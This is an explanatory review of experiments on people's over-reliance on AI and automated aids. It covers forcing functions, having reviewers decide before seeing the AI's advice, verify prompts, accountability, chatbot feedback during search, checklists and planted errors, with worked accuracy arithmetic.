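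Needless doubt also does more harm when a chatbot is more accurate. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had treated answers that came with sources as they did in the experiment, they would have been right about 71% of the time, because they rejected more than a quarter of the right answers. Accepting every answer would have made them right 95% of the time. The gap may be smaller in practice, since the questions were unusually counterintuitive and people might trust a better model more.

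People seem to adjust their trust to how accurate a model has been. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises an experiment in which the accuracy people had observed affected their acceptance of a model's answers more than the model's stated confidence did. This is sensible on average, but it means someone who has seen a long run of right answers may pay little attention to a warning on the next one. The errors that remain may also be harder to notice. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will lose the clue that Si's participants used most when they had only an explanation.

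Warnings also become less reliable as errors become rarer. Suppose a system flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, it raises 425 flags, and 400 of them are correct. If only 10 are wrong, it raises about 58 flags, and 8 are correct. A reader who follows up every flag will find no error about six times out of seven, and may stop following them up. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of automated citation checkers, describes the same problem and concludes that checking with a language model is useful mainly where errors are common, or where a person reviews the flags afterwards.

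Even when few individual claims are wrong, many answers can contain a mistake. If an answer contains ten claims and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is almost 10%. Checking all ten would take a long time, and most of the errors might not matter. A patient reading about labetalol could reasonably check the dose but not the drug's history.

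## Review procedures that make people look before they accept

Few people open the sources a chatbot cites, and many of those who do still accept wrong answers. Besides displaying sources, an organisation can add a step that reviewers can't skip, such as writing down their own answer before they see the algorithm's. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function*. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. The step may lead people to look up more evidence or to think harder about what they already have, or it may only delay the same decision. Most experiments recorded people's decisions but not what they looked up, so the reason for any improvement is often uncertain.

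### Deciding first, waiting or asking

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested forcing functions on 199 Americans recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them with estimates of flavour similarity and the carbohydrates saved. In a quarter of the meals, it recommended replacing an ingredient other than the one highest in carbohydrates. Participants could notice this error from the photograph, without opening any hidden evidence.

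One forcing function made participants answer before they saw the recommendation, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the recommendation while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The third showed the recommendation only if they clicked a button to ask for it. The researchers compared these with displays that showed the recommendation immediately and with a version without AI. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove, and its second row is calculated from the others.

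| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. On meals where the AI's advice was wrong, accuracy rose from 8% to 27%, a little under half of the way to the 49% that people achieved without AI. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, apparently because people also rejected more right advice. If accuracy really falls by the calculated five points when the AI is right, forcing functions improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, forcing functions would, by the same figures, make people about four points less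 accurate. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages.

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show which works best. Because the photograph contained all the evidence, any benefit must have come from looking or thinking more carefully, or from keeping an answer formed before the advice appeared. If people who decided first had always kept their good answers, they would have been right on about 49% of the meals with wrong advice. The average across the forcing functions was only 27%, and no version stood out, so many of these people probably abandoned a right answer when they saw the wrong advice.

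According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The average ratings show a milder trade-off. Participants found the forcing functions more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not trust them significantly less, find the task harder or feel significantly less willing to use the system. The abstract's claim rests on correlations between individuals' ratings and their results. People who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, but that would be expected with any design.

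The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of people with a high need for cognition who gave a fully correct answer, naming both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. Among those with a low need, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be due to chance. But both groups became much better at identifying the ingredient to remove, rising from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. People with a low need for cognition therefore seem to have noticed the AI's mistake about as often, but had more trouble finding the best replacement on their own.

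Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They were especially ineffective for people with a low need for cognition. Results may differ because a pause helps only if the reviewer can use it to find the error. Anyone can look again at a photograph of a meal, but a second look at a patient's file may not reveal whether a prediction of violence is wrong.

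Another approach is to explain only part of a recommendation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations reduced over-reliance among 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. According to *AI Watchdog*, however, partial solutions in work of this kind helped more than no explanation but less than a complete solution. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It may therefore help more to make checking easier than to slow down acceptance.

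### The AI's answer before or after one's own

Radiologists have long training and their own routines, so they may respond differently from people recruited online when they have to answer before seeing an AI's results. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI estimated the probability of each finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw these results from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then clicked a button to see the AI's results and could revise their answers.

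| | AI from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct overall | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | about 190 s | about 190 s |

(The rows on right and wrong AI results cover only findings on which experts seldom disagree.)

As in the experiment with meals, people who decided first did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. By these figures, deciding first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong about 6% of the time. The differences and the sample are both small, so the true threshold could be quite different. Radiologists would still be right to record their own diagnoses first if accepting a false result did far more harm than rejecting a true one.

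Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48% of the findings it rated at 60% to 65%, which had a red triangle, but only 20% of those it rated at 55% to 59%, which did not. Radiologists who decided first reported 40% and 25%. They had made nearly all their decisions before the triangles appeared, so their 15-point gap probably reflects real differences between the two sets of findings. The other group's gap was 28 points, which suggests that the triangles added about 13 points to the gap.

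Radiologists who decided first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. The AI alone was right 94% of the time, so they missed a lot of useful help. They also rated it as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first may have replaced the radiologists' bias towards the AI's answer with a bias towards their own. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when the reversal improved the result.

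This may also explain why deciding first took no extra time, since people who seldom reconsider an answer don't need long to compare it with another. But there were only 19 radiologists, and they took from about one minute per X-ray to more than six, so the study could easily have missed a moderate delay.

Seeing the AI's output first made little difference to whether radiologists reported findings that needed immediate care. Of those the AI had flagged, radiologists reported 67% when they saw its output from the start and 65% when they decided first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. This is weaker evidence because the researchers did the analysis after seeing the results. If the pattern holds, a clinic that requires a first diagnosis for everything would gain least on the most urgent findings, perhaps because radiologists already examine those carefully.

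In the German hiring experiment by Langer and colleagues, participants received a ranking of the applicants before hearing them, after making a first choice, or not at all. Those who received it after choosing gained confidence more quickly than the others in their ability to select staff, although they did not choose significantly better. For most of them the ranking agreed with their first choice, so it probably felt like confirmation that they had chosen well. Because the ranking was always right, the experiment can't show whether choosing first protects people against a bad one. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants who saw the ranking before choosing did not feel significantly less responsible for the decision.

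### Instructions to verify

An easier procedure is to tell people to check. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 144 students in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid gave six wrong directions and missed six events.

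The students formed 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every direction from the aid. In training, some students heard that they could check the aid's directions, and others heard that they must. A third group learned that they must check, that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and what errors this causes.

| Training | Wrong directions followed (of 6) |
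|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, with the errors explained | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of the errors made a significant difference. Requiring students to check may have had a small effect, but the experiment was too small to tell. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member had a detectable effect, although the second person's duties included watching for events. None of these measures reduced the number of events the students missed. Even the best-trained crews followed 43% of the wrong directions.

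The prompt may have failed because it appeared beside both right and wrong directions, so it didn't indicate when to look. In the car-buying experiment, by contrast, red highlighting marked only improbable measurements and led to useful second queries. Students in the flight simulation also needed little persuading that the aid was fallible. In another experiment that Skitka describes, students with the same aid underestimated its accuracy, at about 82% instead of 94%, but still followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong directions.

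Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases. In the flight simulation, teaching students about the errors helped, but prompting them with the word "Verify" did not. The results are compatible because people can ignore a prompt but not a screen that withholds the recommendation. The students' button presses don't show whether those who learned about the errors looked at the gauges more often or only trusted them more when they conflicted with the aid.

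### Answering for the result or for the method

An organisation can also make reviewers answer for their decisions. Under *outcome accountability*, a recruiter has to answer for whether she chose a good applicant, while under *process accountability* she has to explain how she chose. Process accountability should reward good search more reliably, because outcomes depend on luck as well as on the recruiter's care.

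In the Graz hiring experiment, a notice about legal responsibility had no detectable effect, but accountability has sometimes helped people who use automated aids. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a flight simulation made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both conditions are closer to outcome accountability than to process accountability. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80%, but accountability eliminated the difference.

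*Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only afterwards. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so an airline can't assume that telling pilots they are accountable would bring the same benefit.

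The direct comparisons of process and outcome accountability come from experiments without an automated aid. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, cite a common reference, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), as showing that having to justify a judgement made people's confidence match their accuracy better but also made them take irrelevant information into account more often. A recruiter who has to explain her choice might therefore read more of each file but also give weight to irrelevant details such as an applicant's hobbies.

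de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each clue contributed separately to the answer. A recruiter who adds points for experience to points for a test has a task like this. The advantage did not extend to tasks in which the clues interacted, as when experience counts only if it is recent.

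Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit from explaining judgements in either kind of task. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. One group had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgements well enough for another person to reproduce them. They didn't know in advance which ones. On new bugs, their typical error was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 50, compared with 5.5 for people who explained nothing. In a second experiment with 110 people, in which the clues simply added up, the errors were 6.2 with explaining and 5.8 without. The statistical analysis of the first experiment favoured the conclusion that explaining made no difference to accuracy. It only made people less confident about the judgements they had to explain.

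The two sets of results may not conflict. De Langhe and colleagues compared process accountability with outcome accountability, while Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with no accountability. Both could be right if being accountable for the outcome makes people judge worse. Being accountable for accuracy helped in the flight simulation, perhaps because the students knew they could be accurate by glancing at a gauge that was always right. But someone who doesn't yet know what makes a bug poisonous can't improve just by trying harder.

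The bug pictures displayed all the evidence, so participants had nothing to look up. The experiments therefore don't show whether a recruiter would open more files if she had to explain which ones she had read and why she accepted or rejected the ranking. Writing an explanation for every decision would take time, and she could write a plausible one after accepting the top applicant without reading that applicant's file.

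### Feedback on the search

Software can also give people feedback while they are still gathering evidence. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) asked 54 people to make three choices, each between two fictional options, with no algorithm recommending either. Participants could click to reveal 25 pieces of information about each option, one at a time. They lost 3 points for each piece they revealed and earned 50 points for choosing the better option.

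Some participants had no support. Others could type notes into a chatbot, which summarised the notes and then asked about their priorities or what they still needed to know. The summaries kept the details of each option for one group and gave only the gist for another. Two researchers classified the first third of each search without knowing what support, if any, the participant had.

| Pattern of search | No support | Gist | Detailed summaries |
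|---|---|---|---|
| Compared the options systematically | 19% | 11% | 31% |
| Studied one option, then the other | 74% | 69% | 67% |
| Switched without a clear pattern | 7% | 20% | 2% |

The difference between detailed summaries and no support is less certain than it looks. The percentages correspond to 17 and 10 searches out of 54, and each person contributed three searches. Even if the searches were independent, an ordinary chi-squared test would give a *p*-value of about 0.12. The study's follow-up test found a clear difference only between detailed and gist summaries. In the preliminary experiment, people with detailed summaries compared the options systematically about as often as those without support (80% and 82%), although that classification had only two categories.

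In the researchers' model, the chatbot increased correct choices by about 18 percentage points, and the benefit was largest when important and unimportant information came in random order. But people with gist summaries chose about as well overall as those with detailed ones, although they compared the options systematically only about a third as often. Systematic comparison therefore can't explain most of the improvement. The improvement may have come from people revealing more information with either kind of summary, or from taking notes and answering the chatbot's questions, which could have made them think more carefully.

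People with the chatbot also spent 28 more points to reveal about nine more pieces of information. Their chance of winning 50 points was 18 percentage points higher, which is worth only 9 points on average. The extra search therefore left them about 19 points worse off in the choice itself, though they could have recovered the difference through a separate bonus for identifying the most valuable pieces of information.

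### Checklists and unranked lists

People can ignore feedback, but a required evidence checklist would stop a reviewer from accepting a recommendation until she had opened every item needed to test it. This would guarantee a systematic search, though she could still open the items without paying attention to them. None of the experiments covered here compares such a checklist with voluntary checking. The flight students were told that they must verify every direction, but nothing prevented them from breaking that rule. Using the card of regions and signs in the chest X-ray experiment was optional, and the card made people look at the image for longer without clearly improving their decisions. *AI Watchdog* describes a related approach, in which people found it easier to verify and correct an AI's data analysis when it was split into steps and assumptions that they could edit.

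In the Berlin spacecraft experiment with 56 students, a checklist could have prevented at most 7 of the 18 errors, because students had made every necessary check before the other 11. It might have prevented most of the daytime errors in the Berlin spacecraft experiment on sleep loss, where the students who erred had skipped many of the necessary gauges. Typing each reading into a form would be harder for reviewers to do without paying attention than ticking boxes, although this too needs testing.

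An unranked display removes the cue that leads reviewers to read from the top. The closest test comes from an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which one group never saw a ranking. In the first three rounds, this group chose slightly worse than the groups with a ranking, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). The ranking was never wrong, so removing it could not have prevented any errors.

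In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who chose ingredients without AI did much better than the others when the AI was wrong, but worse overall. The Graz researchers' untested proposal is less drastic than withholding advice altogether, because the algorithm could still select the applicants.

### Whether checking becomes routine

A common objection to all these procedures is that people will learn to click through them, and some evidence supports it. The flight students ignored the "Verify" prompt, and some of the Berlin students opened every gauge without taking in the readings. But people don't necessarily check less as they get used to a task. Over three 40-minute blocks, the Berlin students' rate of completing the necessary steps did not fall, and those who had seen the aid fail kept checking thoroughly even as their trust in it recovered.

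None of these experiments lasted long enough to settle the matter. Participants in the meal experiment finished in about 15 minutes, the radiologists read 40 X-rays, and Quan and Chin's participants made three decisions. An employee who has to wait 30 seconds for the AI's advice on each of hundreds of cases may start reading her email in the meantime, which a click log would not show. The organisation would then lose more than two hours for every 250 cases without any change in the decisions.

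### Planted errors

An organisation can test whether reviewers check recommendations by planting errors. It occasionally inserts a wrong recommendation for a case where the right answer is known, records whether the reviewer catches it, tells her afterwards and removes it before anyone acts on it. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Planted errors may also make reviewers check more carefully, because they encounter mistakes more often and learn which ones they missed.

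The closest evidence on planting errors comes from the Berlin experiment, where students who had seen the aid fail once were less likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis than students who had not. But that was a single early failure, and none of the experiments in this report tested planting errors regularly during real work. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors if these are more obvious than the system's real ones.

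Planted errors measure a reviewer's skill only roughly unless there are many of them. If she catches 12 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The organisation also needs to count the correct recommendations she overturns, since she could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

Even if planted errors lead a reviewer to check every recommendation, as intended, her decisions may get worse. Suppose the system is wrong 2% of the time. If she corrects 80% of the wrong recommendations but overturns 5% of the right ones, accuracy on real cases falls from 98% to 94.7%. If she overturns only 1% of the right ones, it rises to 98.6%.
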